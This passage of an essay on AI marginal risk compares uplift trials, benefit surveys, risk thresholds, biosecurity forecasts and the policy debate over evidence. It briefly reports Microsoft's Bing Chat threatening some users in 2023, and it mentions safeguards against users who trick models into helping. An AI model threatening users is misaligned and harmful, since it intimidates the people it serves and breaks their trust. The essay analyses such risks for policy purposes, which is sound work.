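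When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and significantly worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high.

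The gap arose largely in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out necessary information. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. In the worst case, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

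A health service that judged the chatbots by the scores they got on their own would have expected a large benefit, but the comparison group shows there was none. The three models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. It is also weak evidence about misuse, because members of the public can search for medical advice that health services have written for them, and most attackers don't have such a strong substitute.

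AI tutors improved students' scores in a trial that compared them with both human tutors and no tutoring. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students twice on questions like those in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Between the tests, each student spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), and by 0.58 points less than those with human tutors (90% interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more).

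AI tutoring therefore adds about six points for a student who would have had no tutor and roughly nothing for one who would have had a good tutor. Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent because the difference was clearly smaller than 4.09 points. That is a wide margin when the gain over no tutoring is about six points. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

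For a student who cannot afford $75 an hour, the study's reference price for a human tutor, the realistic baseline is no tutor. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session. By the study's estimate, each percentage point gained cost $0.0052 with that tutor and $4.81 with a human, a 918-fold difference. But $75 divided by $4.81 is nearly 16 points, and human tutoring raised scores only about seven points more than unrelated videos did. The estimate seems to include all the improvement between the two tests, even what students gained without a tutor, perhaps by reviewing their mistakes. Subtracting that gain raises the cost of an added point from a human tutor to about $11. The AI tutor's cost per added point rises too, so it is probably still hundreds of times cheaper, but the study's figures measure gross benefit when the trial's data could have been used to calculate net benefit.

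*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial that also compared AI with good teaching, among 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who got help from Google's LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. Tutors praised the questions that LearnLM drafted, so the model partly complemented the tutors, and the comparison doesn't show what pupils would learn from the model by itself.

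A METR trial in early 2025 found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers worked on mature open-source projects in which they had an average of five years' experience, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

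Their five years of experience made the baseline unusually strong. A newcomer to the same program, or an attacker looking for a way into it, would know much less and might gain more from AI. So the slowdown is not good evidence that AI tools of that period were useless to attackers.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools but struggled to keep a comparison group. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, they took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real time savings are probably larger.

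Some developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 75. If the developer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial because doing them without AI would be miserable, the trial will show no benefit.

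The same bias could affect trials of misuse. Beginners in a laboratory may not mind working without AI for eight weeks, but experienced hackers who rely on it might refuse to join, or might bring only tasks they can do without it. Such a trial would underestimate uplift for the users who gain most.

### Seven hours a week and 20 person-years

Many claims about benefits have no comparison group. Codreanu and colleagues, who work mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research. To estimate this, they had to imagine doing the same week's work without AI. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Scientists may be better judges of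 their own work, but the survey can't show whether they are.

Even if the seven-hour figure is accurate, it measures time saved rather than discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI output. A scientist who saves seven hours on reading and coding but still waits as long for laboratory equipment may finish the year with more ideas and the same number of results.

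The seven hours also come from AI as a whole. If one company withdrew its model, most scientists would switch to another and lose perhaps a few minutes. So the figure should be compared with an estimate of the harm that all AI models together have added to what was possible before them. Comparing it with the harm that one model adds to its rivals' would repeat the first double standard in a less obvious form, because the analyst would be measuring the benefit against a world without AI and the harm against a world that still has the rival models.

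*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) provides even weaker evidence about the counterfactual. It analyses more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on an OpenAI plan for academic researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this was a prediction by people who had chosen to use ChatGPT. The messages show that reading and writing make up over half of an average scientist's AI use, but not what those scientists would have done without it.

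A computer-checked proof is much stronger evidence of what a model has achieved, because nobody has to trust the model or a scientist's memory to know that the proof is correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

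To show what such work used to cost, Anthropic points to seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years. The original team's accounts show how much this baseline depends on what one includes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 person-years for the whole project and estimates that doing it again would take less than ten. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the team worked, give separate figures for the proof:

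| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Whole project, including design and programming | 25 |
| Verifying the kernel and building the general tools for it | 22 |
| Verifying the kernel alone | 12 |
| Verifying it again with the tools already built | 6 |

The last figure best reflects what experts could do today without AI, because the tools built for seL4 still exist. Using 20 years instead of six makes the benefit look more than three times as large.

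The two projects also proved different things. The seL4 team proved that 7,500 lines of code do what their specification requires. Claude proved that certain test programs, built from the libraries, finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude's proofs apply to a simplified model of one type of computer, and the libraries may still have other bugs. Claude's guarantee is weaker but covers far more software, so dividing one project's hours by the other's does not measure how much faster AI is.

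Another project by the same partner, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, gives a closer comparison. AI models translated the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from one proof language into another and proved the translations correct. They did 97% without help. People then solved six very hard ones in about two days, and the models finished the rest. The company estimates that doing the whole task by hand would have taken three person-months. Both figures refer to the same task, but the three months is an estimate and the two days leave out the time spent building the system.

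Hardly anyone would have spent years proving things about the 123 libraries by hand, so the labour saved may not matter much. Without AI, most of these proofs would not exist, and in that sense very little of the benefit would have come about anyway.

But the proofs are useful only if they make software safer, and the libraries already had fuzz tests for that purpose. These tests run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The added benefit of the proofs is protection against failures that the tests would have missed. That benefit is evidently more than zero, since Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, but we can't tell from the proofs how many attacks they will prevent.

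### Weighing harms more heavily

One good reason to be stricter about harms than benefits is that some harms are irreversible. If a developer delays a useful model by six months, most users still get the benefits later, but nobody can undo a death or recall an open-weight model. But some delayed benefits are also lost for good, as when a patient dies before a new drug arrives.

Victims also have not agreed to the risk. A tenant chooses to use the Icelandic model and can stop, but a pensioner who loses money to an AI-written letter may never have used the model. The savings of 1,000 tenants do not repay that loss unless somebody transfers the money. Many people would therefore object to simply adding up gains and losses, even if they agreed on every figure.

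Benefits are also easier to measure than harms. Researchers can study what happens when thousands of students use an AI tutor, but they cannot stage biological attacks to see how much harm AI adds. An analyst may therefore reasonably use a cautious estimate of added harm, near the top of the plausible range. Using that estimate does not settle who should have to produce better evidence.

All three are reasons to give added harm more weight. None is a reason to stop subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway. If w is the weight on harm, an analyst can write

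value of the skill = added benefit − w × added harm

and apply it to the earlier example, in which the skill adds 30 units of benefit and 3 of harm. With a weight of 5, the value is 30 − 15 = 15, so the skill is still worthwhile. If the added harm could plausibly be as high as 8 units, a cautious analyst who uses that figure gets 30 − 40 = −10 and rejects the skill. Someone who disagrees can see whether the dispute is about the weight, the best estimate or the degree of caution.

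An analyst who leaves out the subtraction also gives harm extra weight, but without saying how much. Moreover, the hidden weight depends on how easily people could have done the harm by other means. For a skill whose users do 10 units of harm:

| Share of the harm that would have happened anyway | Added harm | Weight implied by counting all 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 70% | 3 | 3.3 |
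| 95% | 0.5 | 20 |

The hidden weight is largest when withholding the skill would prevent the least harm. Irreversibility and lack of consent don't justify this pattern, because they apply equally to deaths caused by new methods and deaths caused by old ones.

Crediting benefits in full creates the opposite error, because it most overstates the value of skills that honest users would miss least. If nine models already wrote fluent Icelandic, a tenth would get credit for every letter its customers wrote with it, even if they could all have used one of the other nine.

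There is sometimes a case for deliberately ignoring a benefit. The French rule for trams ignores the lives saved when motorists switch to the tram, so designers have to keep trams safe even when a more dangerous tram would still save lives overall. An AI developer faces a similar choice about safeguards. Suppose a safeguard cuts the skill's added harm from 3 units to 1 and its added benefit from 30 to 29. The safeguard is worth having if a unit of harm counts for more than half as much as a unit of benefit. The 29 units of benefit that remain either way don't affect that choice.

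## How much added risk should count

To decide whether to restrict a skill, developers and regulators need an estimate of the harm it adds and a rule for which increases in risk to act on. In the plainest sense, a skill is risk-increasing if its marginal risk is above zero. But telephones and printers also help fraudsters a little, and hardly anyone wants to restrict them.

### Four rules applied to one model

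In the earlier table of baselines, fraudsters commit 20 frauds a year with the tools of 2021, 27 with a developer's previous Icelandic model and 30 with its new one. Suppose each fraud costs the victim 1,000 euros, and the new model gives honest users 12,000 euros of benefit a year that they would not otherwise have had. With some invented limits, the new model passes two rules and fails two:

| Rule | Figure that matters | Result |
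|---|---|---|
| A model may not add any harm | 3 added frauds | Fails |
| A model may add at most 5 frauds a year | 3 added frauds | Passes |
| All developers together may add at most 8 frauds a year to the 2021 level | 10 added frauds | Fails |
| A model's added benefit must be at least three times its added harm | 12,000 euros against 3,000 | Passes |

The first rule resembles the French one for trams, and it prevents risk from building up gradually, as it can when baselines move. But nobody can prove that an increase is exactly zero. The Active Site trial's results were consistent with anything from a 25% loss to a 160% gain at a typical laboratory task. A larger trial would narrow that range, but it couldn't rule out a small increase unless the model hindered people. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to forbid almost everything.

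A limit for each model is easier to apply, because a developer needs to know only what its own model adds. But *Marginal risk is BS* points out that developers can get around it by releasing models more often. For example, a model that adds eight frauds would break a limit of five, but two releases that add four each would both pass. A yearly limit for each developer would prevent this, though the critic who wrote the post had not seen anyone propose one. It would not restrain the industry as a whole. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

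A shared cap deals with this directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a partial precedent from American rocket launches. Regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the others would have failed the old rule but would pass the new one.

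A launch company controls all three dangers, but an AI developer does not control its rivals' models, so somebody would have to divide the cap among developers. In the Icelandic example, the industry is two frauds over its limit. If the cap were allocated first come, first served, the latest developer would have to remove both, even if its model added less than the others. Equal shares would give a company with a thousand users the same allowance as one with a hundred million. Either way, the system would need an authority that can check every developer's estimates.

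Of the four rules, only weighing harm against benefit allows a large added risk if the benefit is large enough. Its result depends on the chosen ratio. The new model passes at three to one but would fail at five to one. Maritime regulators took their ratio from aviation, where they compared the risk of a death with company revenue, their measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because it may leave out much of the value of scientific advances.

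Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and many harms have no price. Planners for climate and disaster risks sometimes use robust decision making instead, testing each option against many possible futures and looking for one that does acceptably in most. Hardly anyone has tried this for frontier AI.

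Regulators can also combine rules. An Icelandic version of the British ALARP principle might forbid any model that adds more than five frauds a year, and require developers of less harmful models to take every precaution unless it costs far more than it is worth.

Setting the limit on added risk before testing a model makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily push the total towards the result the company wants.

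### What forecasters expect for epidemics

Police can count frauds, but limits on rare catastrophes have to rely mostly on judgement. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median answers were:

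| Assumption | Yearly risk | Difference from 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The safeguards were closed weights, protection against users who try to trick models into helping, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. At face value, these measures remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the risk without the AI skill would probably fall below 0.3%. The skill might still add more than 0.1 percentage points to that lower risk.

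The experts expected slightly more risk from a good test score than from half of non-experts being able to make a virus, which is odd because the second is much closer to the harm itself. The difference may be noise. Or experts told to assume that AI had passed a hard test by early 2026 may also have assumed that it was advancing quickly in other ways. If so, the 1.2 points include more than the effect of that one skill.

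The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold, but a ratio shows how much harm a skill adds only when combined with a base rate, and forecasters disagree greatly about the base rate. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters a similar question. A quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Suppose one forecaster from each end accepts that a skill multiplies the risk by five, and that an epidemic would kill exactly 100,000 people:

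| Base rate | Risk with the skill | Added risk | Expected added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.025% | 0.02 points | 20 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 points | 4,000 |

The two estimates give the same ratio but differ 200-fold on the harm. A rule against doubling the risk would exclude the skill under either estimate, while a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would exclude it only under the higher one. Even a perfect uplift trial would not settle this disagreement, because it would measure only how much a model helps.

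Most participants in the 2025 survey did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk was now about 1.5%. But the median estimate in the later survey by Parry and colleagues was only 0.3%, even before forecasters learned the Active Site results. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

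The later survey polled a different group, and its question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the gap between the two surveys does not simply reflect a change of mind. The two surveys' results are closer on practical ability. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that half the people in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks, the median risk estimate was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey. Forecasters may have come to treat a high test score as weaker evidence of danger than success in a laboratory.

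*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the deaths that would follow from a possible trial result. The estimate covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately. It assumes that AI gives another 10% of science and engineering graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helps with planning, with no new safeguards. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

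The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI skills and 0.15% to 13% with them. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave lower medians, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 without the skills to 8,000 with them. The skills would exceed a limit of 1,000 added deaths a year on both central estimates, Righetti's 12,000 and the reviewers' 6,000. They would exceed a limit of 10,000 only on Righetti's estimate. So even rough estimates can settle whether to reject the skills if the limit is far enough from them.

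### Who has to produce the evidence

With estimates this uncertain, people disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with existing computer systems. He wrote this after California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

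The argument has some merit. Laws that governments developed over decades for computer systems already apply to AI. New rules aimed at the wrong problem can waste effort or even weaken security. Casado thinks attempts to put "backdoors" into phones and encryption have done so. People have also raised false alarms. Many considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but Casado thinks the far more powerful models used for years since then have had minimal effects on security threats. Fears that deepfakes would swing the 2024 US presidential election also seemed unfounded.

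Restricting an AI skill can do harm even when the skill adds nothing to what attackers could already do. Suppose a law forbids companies to offer models that write Icelandic letters about money, but fraudsters can already download a free model that writes them equally well. The law prevents no fraud, and tenants who can't run the free model lose help with their letters. Inspectors also spend time enforcing the law that they could have spent on bank accounts used for fraud.

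In late 2024 there was good reason to ask for better evidence about biology in particular. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were early and often speculative, or used immature or unclear methods. The trials published in 2026 have partly filled that gap. They support some of the caution, since novices gained much less from models in laboratory work than in tasks on a computer, but they don't support the idea that models add nothing.

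Casado also uses "marginal risk" unusually narrowly, to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If a model raised fraud from 20 cases to 30, the usual definition would count the ten extra cases as marginal risk, but Casado's would not, because fraud is an old crime. Fortune (2024) reports that Casado acknowledged a bias as a venture capitalist and hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

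Seventeen academics, including the computer scientists Rishi Bommasani, Dawn Song and Fei-Fei Li, took a more moderate position in a 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies and recommended research on the marginal risk of each kind of danger.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and often have reasons not to publish it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science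 was still uncertain.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how they work, such as by requiring them to keep records. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to list nutrition facts on packages is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

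They list 15 such measures. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, monitor how people use the models and report serious incidents. One objection is that this information might lead to stricter laws later. They answer that it would do so only by persuading lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

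Process rules have downsides too. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which seems fair for a form that a large company fills in once. Independent testing costs more, and the Active Site trial alone cost $1.9 million. Casper and colleagues' historical comparison is also selective, because the dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels were real. The feared flood of disinformation did not follow GPT-2. These examples don't show how often early warnings about a new technology turn out to be right.

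Critics have a stronger case when they object that the proposed research has no clear end point. Anyone who wants to wait until marginal risk is "understood" should say what result would be enough, because otherwise opponents of regulation can always ask for another study. One possible standard is a trial in which success rises by half even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

Restricting an AI skill can be worthwhile even if the restriction is probably useless. Suppose it would cost honest users 10,000 euros a year. There is a 30% chance that the skill adds 40 frauds a year, which would cost victims 40,000 euros in total, and a 70% chance that it adds none. Restricting the skill immediately avoids an expected loss of 12,000 euros a year, for a net gain of 2,000 euros.

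Suppose a year-long study could find out which is true. A government that waits for the result and restricts the skill only if it adds fraud gives up 2,000 euros in the first year. After that, it gains an expected 9,000 a year (30% of 30,000) instead of 2,000. If nobody does the study, waiting gains nothing. This calculation supports Casado's preference for knowing first, but it also supports making somebody do the study. It assumes that a year's delay does no lasting damage, which may be false for an epidemic or an open-weight release.

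The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lead to ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely largely on process rules. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, a16z still asks that any new laws be evidence-based and clearly define marginal risks.

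### What official and industry bodies ask for

The US government took a middle position in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, published the report on open-weight models that the 2023 executive order had requested. The agency considered the risks and benefits these models add beyond those of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions then or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and prepare to act if necessary. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

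The AI industry has its own test for which dangers need special treatment. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that companies' safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- The model adds risk and is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, with many casualties or tens of billions of dollars of damage.
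- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could happen very quickly or be irreversible.

The Icelandic model might have the first feature but clearly lacks the second, so a company's ordinary policies would cover this kind of fraud. A model that writes no better than a translator can still lead to more fraud because it is cheaper, so "similarly effective" needs careful interpretation.

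The Frontier Model Forum does not settle which baseline companies should use. It warns that a fixed historical baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and that a moving one allows "risk creep". One solution it mentions is for every developer to keep its safeguards at least as strict as the current industry norm, and to share enough information for others to do the same. This would not help if the norm were too low.

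Outside reviewers have criticised companies for leaving the acceptable level of risk vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score for risk tolerance after version 3.0 of its framework allowed comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model. In the framework, the company promised to assess risk "holistically" and balance safety with innovation, but gave no method for doing so.

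Most companies set their limits in terms of skills rather than harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such limits often show that harm is possible but not how likely it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends starting with an acceptable level of risk, modelling the routes to harm, and working out which skills would push the risk above that level. Righetti's estimate does part of this in reverse, going from a skill to expected deaths.

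Other industries set acceptable probabilities for accidents, but they have not agreed on a figure that AI regulators could copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. These limits usually apply to one activity or installation, so they can't be compared directly with the worldwide risk of an epidemic. But forecasters put that risk at about three in a thousand, assuming no new AI skill. Even without AI, the risk would exceed a cap anywhere near the industrial figures, so such a cap could not help anyone distinguish one model from another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore favors limits on the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger.

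The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define acceptable risk and include a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The margin allows for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people bypass. If the limit for the Icelandic model were five added frauds a year and the margin were two, any estimate above three would fail. Companies must also give their reasons for releasing a model. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, stop the release or withdraw the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often lack this safety margin.

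The code is clearest about other companies' models when the risk is theft. Williams and colleagues think it permits comparison with open models in that case, which makes sense because nobody needs to steal a model if an equally capable one is free to download.
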